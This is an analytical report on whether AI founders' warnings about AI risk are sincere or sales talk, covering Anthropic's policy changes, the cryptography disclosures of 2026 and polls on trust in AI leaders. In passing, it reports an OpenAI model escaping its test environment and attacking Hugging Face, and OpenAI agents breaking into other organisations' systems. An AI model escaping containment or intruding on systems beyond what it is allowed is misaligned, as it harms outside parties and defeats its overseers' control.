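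Reporters also had some excuse for focusing on the feud, since Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers on the first day that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". But Toner's testimony that Altman had resisted oversight bore directly on whether anyone inside OpenAI could check its safety claims, and a reporter covering a feud has little reason to dwell on it. Contest framing is less flattering than hero framing because neither man has to be admirable, but it still encourages readers to ask which man they trust rather than who could tell if either was misleading them.

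## Whether AI founders' warnings are sincere or sales talk: the argument since 2023

Altman's former directors accused him of making OpenAI's work look safer than it was. Since 2023 other critics have accused him and his rivals of exaggerating AI's dangers to help sell it. Both accusations could be true, since a founder might exaggerate a distant catastrophe while playing down a fault in a current product.

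The argument over founders' warnings began in earnest on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. The first signatories listed are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, followed by Demis Hassabis, Altman and Amodei. CIO Dive counted more than 300 signatories, including Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, but nobody from Amazon or from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open AI models.

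A founder risked very little by signing. The sentence gives no probability or date and proposes no law, so someone who put the danger at one in a thousand and someone who put it at one in two could both sign. It didn't oblige anybody to stop building AI, and none of the three founders' laboratories stopped. Altman had also been saying such things for years. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* recalls that he told a 2015 conference AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime.

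### The case that warnings are advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the sceptics' term *criti-hype* in a 2021 essay, before ChatGPT existed. It describes criticism that accepts a promoter's inflated claims but treats them as a reason for dread instead of hope. For example, a critic who warns that social media companies can control people's minds repeats what those companies tell advertisers. Vinsel was complaining about academics and journalists, but the host of a Vice podcast episode with him, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, extended the complaint to predictions of AI doom, adding that "that's what people tell you when they're selling something".

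When founders warn about AI themselves, they can advertise its power without needing a critic to do it for them. A newspaper that reports a founder's fear of human extinction also reports that the founder's company is close to making the most powerful machine in history. A bank choosing a chatbot may care only about the claim that the company's technology is powerful.

Sceptics also argue that companies gain from these warnings, since investors may pay more for a company whose AI seems powerful enough to be dangerous. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* argues that portraying AI as dangerous also suggests that only a few companies can build it safely, and notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, told Axios that the gloomy talk was "part fundraising" and partly a way for the companies to justify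 their existence.

Established companies could benefit from regulation too, as Marcus warned at Altman's first hearing. Ted Cruz and left-wing politicians critical of Silicon Valley have both made versions of this argument. A company can also profit from fear without a new law, by supporting rules for future systems while resisting rules for the products it sells now. Altman's 2023 testimony and OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels fit that description fairly well.

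Finally, attention to a future catastrophe may leave less for people AI is already hurting. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes this complaint about Anthropic in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She thinks the company has worried too much about catastrophes and too little about ordinary errors and misuse since its first safety policy. Criminals have used its chatbot, Claude, in fraud schemes and in attempts to write malware.

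None of these arguments requires a founder to lie. A founder may sincerely fear AI, notice that audiences and investors listen closely when the subject comes up, and raise it more often.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

Sceptics often cite OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in February 2019. GPT-2 was a program that could continue any passage of text a user gave it. OpenAI released only a small version, with about a twelfth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It said that people might use the full version to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built a text generator too dangerous to release. Amodei, then a senior research leader at OpenAI, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

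OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In the meantime it had set up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion. The warning gave OpenAI a lot of free publicity just before it sought investment, but the order of events doesn't prove that Microsoft invested because of the warning.

The staged release produced some evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the program's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version half its size. Releasing the full model therefore added little risk of that kind. Holding it back may have protected nobody, because by August two graduates of Brown University had built their own copy for about $50,000 worth of computing.

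The alarm over GPT-2 was probably wrong about the model itself, since the full release brought no flood of convincing fake news, but it was right about the technology, because later chatbots made such text easy for anyone to produce. Founders often don't separate these two claims, which makes them hard to evaluate. A founder who says "this is dangerous" can point to the present model if it does harm and to future models if it doesn't.

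OpenAI used a similar approach in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first. Like GPT-2's release, this was good publicity, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the warning concerned a specific ability of one model, and OpenAI's agents had by then broken into other organisations' systems. Restricting a model also costs a company sales, which GPT-2 had no prospect of earning in 2019.

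### Executives who don't warn

If talk of extinction were good for business, we would expect more companies to engage in it. In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely reviewed in The Obsolete Newsletter what the leaders of the biggest technology companies had said. Nine of the ten most valuable companies in the world were technology firms, and Musk was the only one of their current leaders who had stated outright that AI threatened human existence. Mark Zuckerberg had called such fears "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos had called them overhyped, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said he was "not at all worried" about AI becoming as capable as people.

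Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI companies use, so it had as much to gain from excitement about AI as anyone. Its market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, sounded relaxed about the risks.

Lovely's survey is good evidence against the idea that the whole industry uses doom as marketing, but it is weaker evidence about the laboratories. Microsoft and Amazon had large, profitable businesses that frightened regulators might damage. A young laboratory with few customers had more reason to seem important, so talk of doom could work as marketing for it even if it was useless to the larger companies.

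Lovely also noticed that the founders who warned had softened their tone as their companies grew. Six months after Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark about the greatest threat to humanity, Altman said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and a year later, in *The Intelligence Age*, he didn't mention extinction. Lovely attributed this to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, though he acknowledged that the founders' opinions might really have changed.

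The theory that founders' warnings are marketing predicts nothing if loud, quiet and renewed warnings all count as marketing. A sceptic could explain the softening by saying that founders frighten people when they need attention and calm them when regulation approaches. But in late 2026, when regulation was closer than ever, Altman again named losing control of AI as one of his two greatest fears and Amodei asked the industry to slow down. It is still plausible that particular warnings helped particular companies at particular moments, but somebody would have to show it case by case.

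The argument that AI companies use warnings to win regulation that burdens small competitors is also too broad. Lovely points out that Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, so they plainly didn't want every safety law they could get. But the bill covered only very expensive models and would not have burdened small competitors, so their opposition doesn't show that they would refuse a law that did. In the United States nobody has passed a licensing scheme that shuts out small firms, and Altman, who had proposed licences, later argued against prior approval. The evidence better supports the charge that companies warn about future dangers while resisting binding rules now.

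The charge that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms has the least support. The news coverage that Allaham and colleagues analysed gave more space to social and legal harms than to extinction. In survey experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about AI catastrophe made people more worried about it without making them less worried about present harms. Neither study tests Khlaaf's complaint, though, which is about how one company spends its effort.

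### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

Concern about machines escaping control is much older than the AI companies, so it did not begin as a way to sell their chatbots. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that it would be the last invention people need make if it stayed docile enough to be controlled.

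Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares run a research institute that has warned about AI for over two decades. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, part of an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that they told Altman and Musk, before the two founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish, and that they advised Amodei against building ever larger models. So some of the people who made the founders afraid of AI have spent years asking them to stop building it.

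This refutes the claim that companies invented the fear, but the early warners aren't perfectly neutral either. Their institute relies on donors who share its concerns, and Yudkowsky and Soares have books to sell and decades of reputation at stake. Some founders also got their fears from that same small circle, so Altman and Yudkowsky agreeing doesn't count as two independent opinions. Warnings from Hinton and Bengio are stronger evidence, because both helped to create the technology and came to fear it late in their careers. But their fellow Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, who worked for Meta at the time, thought the fears were overblown and accused AI companies of spreading them to capture regulators. Expertise alone therefore doesn't settle the matter, and LeCun's employer had an interest too.

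Yudkowsky and Soares's strongest reply is that a speaker's motive has no bearing on how a very capable machine would behave, so the danger may be real even if talking about it is profitable. They concede that questions about motive "can tell us a little about how much to trust the CEOs".

A founder's motive affects how much a warning is worth as evidence. As the worked probabilities earlier show, if a founder would warn of extinction whether or not it was likely, the warning gives a listener no evidence of how likely it is. Many sceptics go further and treat a self-serving warning as a sign that the danger is fake, which would follow only if founders were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. The same discount applies to Huang's reassurances as to Altman's warnings, since Huang sells chips to everybody.

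This is the strongest of the arguments, but it requires people to set aside the founders and examine the case itself. Hardly anyone has the time or training to do that, so most people will have to choose who else to listen to.

### Amodei and Anthropic

Amodei is the hardest case because so much of his public image rests on his warnings. If he means them, he is building something he thinks could be disastrous, and if he doesn't, little of that image would remain.

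The evidence that Dario Amodei means his warnings is fairly good. In 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, he was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper on how learning systems might cause harm by accident. He has kept up the theme since his company became rich. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) reports that one warning essay he published around the start of 2026 ran to 19,000 words. He also keeps promising candour, and in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) he listed "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" among the things the company's founding principle required.

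In August 2026, Dario Amodei wrote on X about why he thought the public disliked AI. According to Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, he blamed a long-standing distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry rather than any executive's gloomy remarks. He wrote that an advertisement promising that AI would cure cancer would not help, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they hadn't yet delivered on their big promises. Until they did, he said, he would keep being honest about the risks.

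Amodei argued that honesty was right, and that it was no worse for public credibility than avoiding the subject, and possibly better. The second reason weakens any claim that he is arguing against his own interest, because a founder who expects candour to win trust stands to gain from it, though he may still be candid.

#### The promise to pause

Anthropic's promises are easier to judge than Amodei's sincerity. In 2023 the company adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the precautions that more capable models would need and committed it to pause if it couldn't meet them. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one developer paused to add protections while others with weaker ones carried on, the world might end up less safe.

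Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had followed Altman's Senate hearing, analyzed the new text in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. As he understood it, Anthropic would now keep pace with its competitors even if a release might be unsafe, and would hold itself to a stricter standard only while it was in the lead. He also objected that nothing in the policy would stop Anthropic from releasing a finished model.

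Anthropic's reasoning isn't absurd, since its absence could make things worse if competitors would carry on regardless and are less careful than it is. But competitors were just as likely to carry on in 2023, when the company made the promise, and a promise to pause is only useful when pausing is expensive. People who believed Anthropic's assurances partly because of that promise now have to allow for the possibility that it will revise later commitments too, including the 14-day wait that Amodei announced in November.

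The change did much less damage to the credibility of the warnings, because a company under competitive pressure to release dangerous models is roughly what Amodei has been telling people to expect. A person can consistently believe him more about the danger than about his company's answer to it, as Häggström did.

#### "Not a safe AI company"

By the autumn, the criticism was coming from people who shared Amodei's fears. In October, after Anthropic's draft bill leaked, Amodei defended the company's founding theory, which it calls a "race to the top". Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that he cited decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as holding back its Mythos model for four months and turning away companies controlled by the Chinese government. A few weeks later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported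 that one group had found Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The organisation that had collected Amodei's signature in 2023 was now asking people to sign a text ending that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signers accused it of warning that self-improving AI might escape control while racing to build it first, and of using its safety image to attract investors, staff and the public. In Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the organisers' case came down to three charges:

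1. Anthropic warned about AI that improves itself, but presented it to investors as a main advantage.
2. It had weakened its scaling policy in February.
3. It had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The second charge is documented. The third has good support in the leaked draft, although Anthropic says the draft was incomplete. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, explained that some of Amodei's ideas about slowing down were too new to have been put into legal language. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that when a company circulates a bill, the bill is what it is asking for. Anthropic had also supported California's SB 53, a mild but real safety law, so "lobbied to weaken" doesn't describe everything it did.

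*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American law requires companies to disclose serious risks in a prospectus, and disclosure protects them from shareholders who later claim they were not told. The passage is therefore weak evidence that the company's warnings are either marketing or sincere. A speech by Daniela Amodei, the company's president, is more telling. At the Nasdaq exchange, hours before trading began, she said Anthropic was unlike other technology companies largely because of its "safety-first" culture. She may well have believed it, but she was using safety to describe the company as its shares went on sale.

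The signers include researchers who want AI development to stop; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up; and several people whose own companies compete with Anthropic or give away the kind of model it sells. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, signed this statement, although nobody from his company had signed the 2023 one. The signers' agreement is more impressive because their motives differ, but they didn't all object to the same thing. An enthusiast for faster AI might sign because Anthropic's warnings encourage regulation, while a campaigner for a pause might sign because the warnings haven't encouraged enough of it.

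Soares, who also signed, accuses Amodei of saying too little about the danger. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), which Soares posted under his username, describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked whether Amodei earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject, and the closest he came to an answer was saying the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Someone about to sell shares, or someone who really thinks the chance is modest, might avoid that question, but someone using extinction as advertising would hardly do so.

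Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, spoke of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". He was describing self-deception, which is knowledge bias, so a founder's sincerity does not answer the charge. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went further and told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". His account is a secondhand report of opinion that nobody could test.

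Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company was still trying to show that it was possible "to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". It has succeeded commercially, since its shares closed their first day worth about $1.76 trillion before falling back towards $1 trillion. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz credited it with bold and costly decisions and with a safety culture that he thought relatively strong but still inadequate. Its supporters and its critics may both be right, because a company can be more careful than its competitors and still not be careful enough.

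The record suggests that Amodei probably believes his warnings and that Anthropic benefits from them. It also gives outsiders less reason than they had in 2023 to believe what the company says about how it will behave under pressure.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint warning that outsiders had already examined. The companies said their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

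It was the latest of several such announcements that year, and outsiders had very different chances of checking them.

| Date | Finding | What the public received | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Anthropic's attacks on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher | A detailed description | Anyone with the code for HAWK; experts for AES |
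| 30 November | Anthropic's theoretical quantum attack on the standards meant to replace today's encryption | Four papers and computer-checkable proofs | A panel of cryptographers, before publication |
| 5 December | Anthropic's and OpenAI's weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Neither the algorithms nor the methods | Government agencies |

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced the July findings, which affected no system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explained why one was easier to check than the other. The attack on a weaker version of HAWK ran in a few hours, so a doubter could run the code and see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was a subtler speed-up, and even with a computer-checked proof, human experts might have to confirm that the theorem matched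 the claim.

The November findings followed two weeks of rumours, including false claims that an AI had broken RSA, one of the most common forms of encryption. A new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, saw the results early and gave people reason to doubt the most frightening rumours. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the panel had calculated the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

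On 2 December the US National Security Agency announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), he added that it was unrelated to that Monday's papers, that there was no immediate threat, and that the public needn't worry about their bank accounts. He wouldn't say who had made the discovery, but two days later the companies said the American announcement had referred to their findings.

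The companies also stood to gain here. Finding a flaw that human cryptographers had missed is a striking advertisement for a model, and the joint statement defended such research on the ground that laboratories in other countries would make similar discoveries anyway. But two governments could have contradicted a false claim, and one had called the discovery valid before the companies put their names to it. Both companies also brought forward their own switch to newer encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027. No agency could check a forecast of extinction in this way, although some of the abilities that such forecasts depend on, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer, can be tested similarly.

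The check did not prevent a week of public confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes officials and laboratories trying to calm fears after conflicting warnings had unsettled the markets. The check also had limits. Whitehouse learned of the discovery from his American counterparts through classified channels, and he didn't tell reporters whether British experts had reproduced it. People outside government still have to trust someone else's account, though the British agency has no AI model to sell, and cryptographers will be able to examine the claim themselves once someone names the algorithms.

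## What polls and message tests show about trust in AI leaders, 2023–2026

Two governments examined the cryptography claims that Anthropic and OpenAI made in December 2026. The public usually has only the company's word for such claims, and pollsters have begun asking people how much they trust the leaders who make them. Trust is low in almost every poll, but the level depends heavily on the question asked.

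### Nine leaders, by name

The most detailed poll on individual leaders, published by CNBC on 13 August 2026, covers only young adults. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reports that Generation Lab, a research firm in Washington, surveyed 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34. The poll asked "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?", and at least 65% of respondents answered "don't trust" for each of nine leaders, according to Wilkins's *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (2026). The trust figures below come from TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026).

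| Leader | Company | Founder? | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | No | 35% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Yes | 31% |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, which owns xAI | Yes | 30% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Yes | 29% |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Yes | 26–29% |
| Sundar Pichai | Alphabet | No | 26% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Yes | 24% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | Yes | 21% |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | Yes | 19% |

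News reports differ on how many people distrust Altman. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* put the figure at about 75%, while Wilkins gives 69%. The 69% figure is almost certainly right, because it and TechSpot's 31% for trust add up to 100%.

The seven founders averaged about 26% and the two hired managers about 31%. Two managers are too few for a real comparison, and Palantir, which works for the military and the immigration authorities, pulls the founders' average down. Still, these figures give no evidence that founding a company earns a leader much trust on AI. Demis Hassabis, who has the strongest scientific record of the main AI founders, wasn't on the list.

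Amodei scored surprisingly low, 7 points below Altman and 5 below Zuckerberg, who has dismissed fears of extinction. Amodei has warned about AI more insistently than anyone else in the table and started a company on the promise of being careful. His warnings may have put people off, but it is at least as likely that many respondents had never heard of him.

Results for young adults also do not represent adults as a whole. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of American adults trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among those aged 18 to 29, the figure fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

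### People without an opinion

For each leader in the table, the published shares for trust and distrust add up to 100%, so either respondents couldn't answer "don't know" or CNBC left those answers out. Someone who has never heard of Amodei and has to choose will probably, and reasonably, say "don't trust".

Other polls suggest there are many such people. In March and April 2026, the polling firm Morning Consult asked American adults whether they trusted various AI companies to do the right thing (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). For Anthropic, 73% had no opinion, 17% trusted it and 9% didn't. For OpenAI, 44% had no opinion, 32% trusted it and 23% didn't. More people trusted Amodei's company than distrusted it, though these respondents were of all ages and were judging the company, not Amodei himself.

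On 6 May Morning Consult also showed 1,048 adults a list of statements about American AI companies. 12% agreed that the companies' leaders were generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% agreed that untrustworthy people ran the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement. When a poll makes people choose, much of this indifference becomes distrust.

An admiring or hostile profile presumably affects readers with no view of the founder more than those who made up their minds years ago. If so, coverage could still change opinions of Amodei a good deal but have little effect on opinions of Musk. This is an inference, since neither poll asked what people had read.

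Ignorance can't explain all the distrust, however. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that wants AI regulated, polled 2,257 likely voters on 24 and 25 November 2025. In its *National AI Toplines* (2025), 12% trusted the technology companies developing AI "to adequately prioritize safety", 70% distrusted them and 19% weren't sure. This question comes closest to asking whether people believe safety assurances, and respondents could say they were unsure. People seem to have fairly firm doubts about the industry and much vaguer ideas about the individuals who run it.

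The wording of the question in YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (13 November 2026) also matters because it groups the heads of all the major AI companies together and concerns trust in general. A respondent could think an executive is truthful about money but bad at judging danger, or dishonest in business but careful with a dangerous product. Reporting bias and knowledge bias produce the same low score on a general question, so we can't tell from the score which one the founder would have to overcome.

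Trust also differs by party. In Morning Consult's figures for leading AI brands, net trust (the share who trusted them minus the share who didn't) was 18.8 points among Republicans, 10.9 among Democrats and 5.9 among independents. The pollster John Gerzema said AI firms other than Anthropic had gained standing on the right in the Harris Poll reported by Axios (2026).

### Executives, scientists and regulators

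Two of the surveys that newspapers cite most often on AI don't measure trust in its leaders. Gallup asked about businesses that use AI, which could mean a bank or a supermarket. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. People could think so because they distrust founders' assurances or because they believe founders' warnings.

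Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The survey compared executives with other sources of guidance on AI safety. Respondents most often chose university researchers and international bodies as the sources they trusted most, followed by researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists, while one in five trusted nobody.

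The exception was the 15% of respondents who scored lowest on a quiz about what AI can already do. They trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university and nonprofit researchers. This fits the older experiments, in which people relied on who was speaking when they couldn't judge the message. But the low scorers were also younger, less educated and more Republican than average, and any of these differences could explain the result. Heavy users and self-described experts were also fairly open to letting companies decide how AI develops, so feeling knowledgeable didn't make people suspicious of the companies.

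Scientists seem to lose some credibility when they work for a company. In an annual survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 74% trusted scientists and 66% trusted "company technical experts", many of whom are also scientists (Fortune, 2024). Neither figure covers chief executives. Academics can be harsher than the public about chief executives. In Axios' *Expert survey* (2023), 56% of computer science professors at leading American research universities called AI companies' leaders at least somewhat disingenuous in asking for regulation. These professors understood the technology and still doubted the leaders' candor, six months after Altman's first Senate hearing.

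People don't necessarily trust regulators more than companies. When Morning Consult asked which institutions could be trusted to use AI responsibly, AI companies had a net score (yes minus no) of −14, universities and schools −3, and the federal government −28. Opinion is also split on who should monitor AI safety. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 adults on 18 August, in which 23% chose a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, 18% chose a coalition of AI technology leaders, and 20% weren't sure. Support for the industry coalition was higher among daily AI users, at 29%.

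In the same survey, 51% said that pausing AI development would increase their trust in AI companies, though only 18% said it would increase it a lot. People predict their own reactions badly, so a better test would be to ask the same people about Anthropic before and after its decision in November to delay training its next model. The Annenberg researchers already have a panel that could do this, since 1,241 of their summer respondents had also answered in the spring.

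By contrast, when the firms Foretell and Echelon Insights asked 1,084 likely voters in 2025 whom they would trust most for information in a company crisis, the chief executive came first. According to Axios' *Direct communication from CEOs builds more trust, per new survey*, 22% chose the chief executive, 20% senior managers, 18% frontline employees and 8% a spokesperson. The lead over senior managers is within the margin of error, and 78% chose somebody or something other than the chief executive. People may also want the boss to appear because the boss is responsible, whether or not they expect the truth. The survey wasn't about AI, but it helps explain why companies put their founders in front of the cameras when something goes wrong.

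### Warnings with and without a famous name

Polls measure what people think of leaders in general. Message tests come closer to measuring how a leader's image affects belief in a particular claim, because respondents react to actual words.

For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, showed voters anonymous quotations about AI in random order from Altman, the investor Marc Andreessen, the White House adviser David Sacks, Senator Josh Hawley and Pope Leo XIV. Voters agreed most with the Pope's quotation, then with Hawley's, and less with Altman's. The quotations made different points, so these results don't measure the effect of Altman's name. To measure that, the researchers would have had to show his quotation to some voters with his name and to others without it.

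#### The Engagious groups

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a test that went wrong and was then repaired. Conservative and liberal men and women in focus groups turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script, so that the researchers could see which passages won them over. The first round was on 28 and 29 July, and the second was on 13 and 20 August.

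The script argued for safety rules, starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then turning to future catastrophes and ending with specific laws. In the first round, its reason for worrying about catastrophe was that Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies making the technology, were worried themselves. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

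Between the rounds, details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The researchers replaced the three founders in the script with this story. Most participants hadn't heard it, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that had sounded like guesswork in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

It is tempting to conclude that events persuade and founders don't. The test can't show that, because the researchers changed the speaker and the evidence at the same time:

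| | Forecast of catastrophe | Real incident |
|---|---|---|
| Founders cited as the reason to worry | First round | Not tested |
| Founders not cited | Not tested | Second round |

If Altman had described the attack himself, it might have worked just as well, or better, because he would have been admitting a failure at his own company. A forecast attributed to nobody might have done as badly as the founders' forecast. The second script also differed by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction and by replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had tested poorly, with a claim that AI is dehumanising.

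Engagious doesn't say how many people took part. Focus groups are usually small, people in them influence one another, and nobody in these groups heard a different script for comparison. The researchers were also trying to find a message that worked rather than learn why it did. Their result is best treated as a hypothesis worth testing in an experiment.

Conservatives were unmoved by the founders' warnings, although the political right trusts AI companies more than the left does. If this pattern is real, some people may believe a company's assurances but disregard its founder's warnings. In the first round, people supported all six policies in the script, such as government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Convincing them that a founder's warning was true would therefore hardly have changed their support for the policies.

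#### The message as the problem

The founders may have failed in July because their script was about extinction, which is hard for anyone to persuade people about.

In June 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed. It found that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, the most common written reason, given by about 36%, was that other problems mattered more, particularly climate change. About 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and others thought the danger was too far off to worry about yet. A more admired signatory might have made the danger seem more likely, but admiration for a founder probably wouldn't make people care less about climate change.

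*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by the Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, offers psychological reasons for the same reluctance. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and stories about the end of humanity contain nothing about their own lives. On this account, concern rises when a message is about nearer harms, such as losing a job. Morning Consult's results are consistent with this, as 39% agreed that AI products had spread misinformation but only 20% agreed that there was a real risk of these products ending human civilisation.

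Yet people don't dismiss extinction when it is presented as one risk among several. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 66% said potential human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, as many as for any other risk listed. The survey quoted no founder, and respondents first read a description of the technology, which the one-sentence statement may have needed.

### An experiment on AI companies

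*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) tested what makes people trust a company that produces AI. The study used vignettes, short descriptions of companies that varied in five qualities. Each quality had a good, a middling and a bad version, giving 243 possible companies.

There were too many companies (243) for one person to rate, so each participant rated 40. Prissé and colleagues treated the first 13 as practice, though participants didn't know this, and analysed the other 27. Because the five qualities varied separately, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the ratings.

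Transparency and benevolence mattered most for trust. In this experiment, a benevolent company was one that foresaw how its technology would benefit society and let customers' feedback guide its development. Trust also increased when a company followed national or international standards instead of its own. Training data quality and product reliability mattered less, which Prissé and colleagues attributed to people assuming that the technology worked well enough for them.

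If people care whether a company means well, as this result suggests, a profile of a founder who gave up a safe career to protect humanity can address that concern without any evidence about the company's tests. But the researchers told participants whether the company listened to its customers. Outside the experiment, people have to judge this from advertisements, news and experience, and the study can't show whether they would use a founder's life story to do so. The researchers left out any story about the companies to keep the reading short. Rating 27 nearly identical descriptions in a row also makes people notice every quality that changes, so a quality may matter more in the experiment than it would to someone reading the news.

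### A test of hero framing

None of these polls or tests randomly assigned some people to read heroic coverage of a founder and others to read plain coverage. An experiment could fill the gap with fairly ordinary methods:

1. Several days beforehand, researchers ask a large sample of adults what they think of AI companies and of a list of leaders, including the founder in the study.
2. They randomly assign each person one of three profiles with the same facts about the product and its safety record. The heroic profile credits the founder's vision and sacrifice. The neutral one credits the same achievements to named teams. The critical one also puts the founder at the centre, but as reckless.
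3. Each person then reads one statement by the founder, with identical wording whichever profile came before. Half read an assurance, for example that tests found a new model safe to release. Half read a warning that the tests found it dangerous.
4. Participants rate the founder's expertise and honesty separately, estimate from 0 to 100 how likely the statement is to be true, and say how likely the founder would be to make it if it were false. At the end they can give part of their payment to a group that campaigns for or against an AI law.
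5. The researchers ask again four weeks later, because the advantage of a trusted speaker faded over that time in the Yale experiment of 1951.

The neutral profile provides the baseline that the Yale experiment lacked. The critical profile helps distinguish the effect of admiration from the effect of attention. If the heroic and critical profiles both increased belief, merely being presented as the person in charge would explain the increase.

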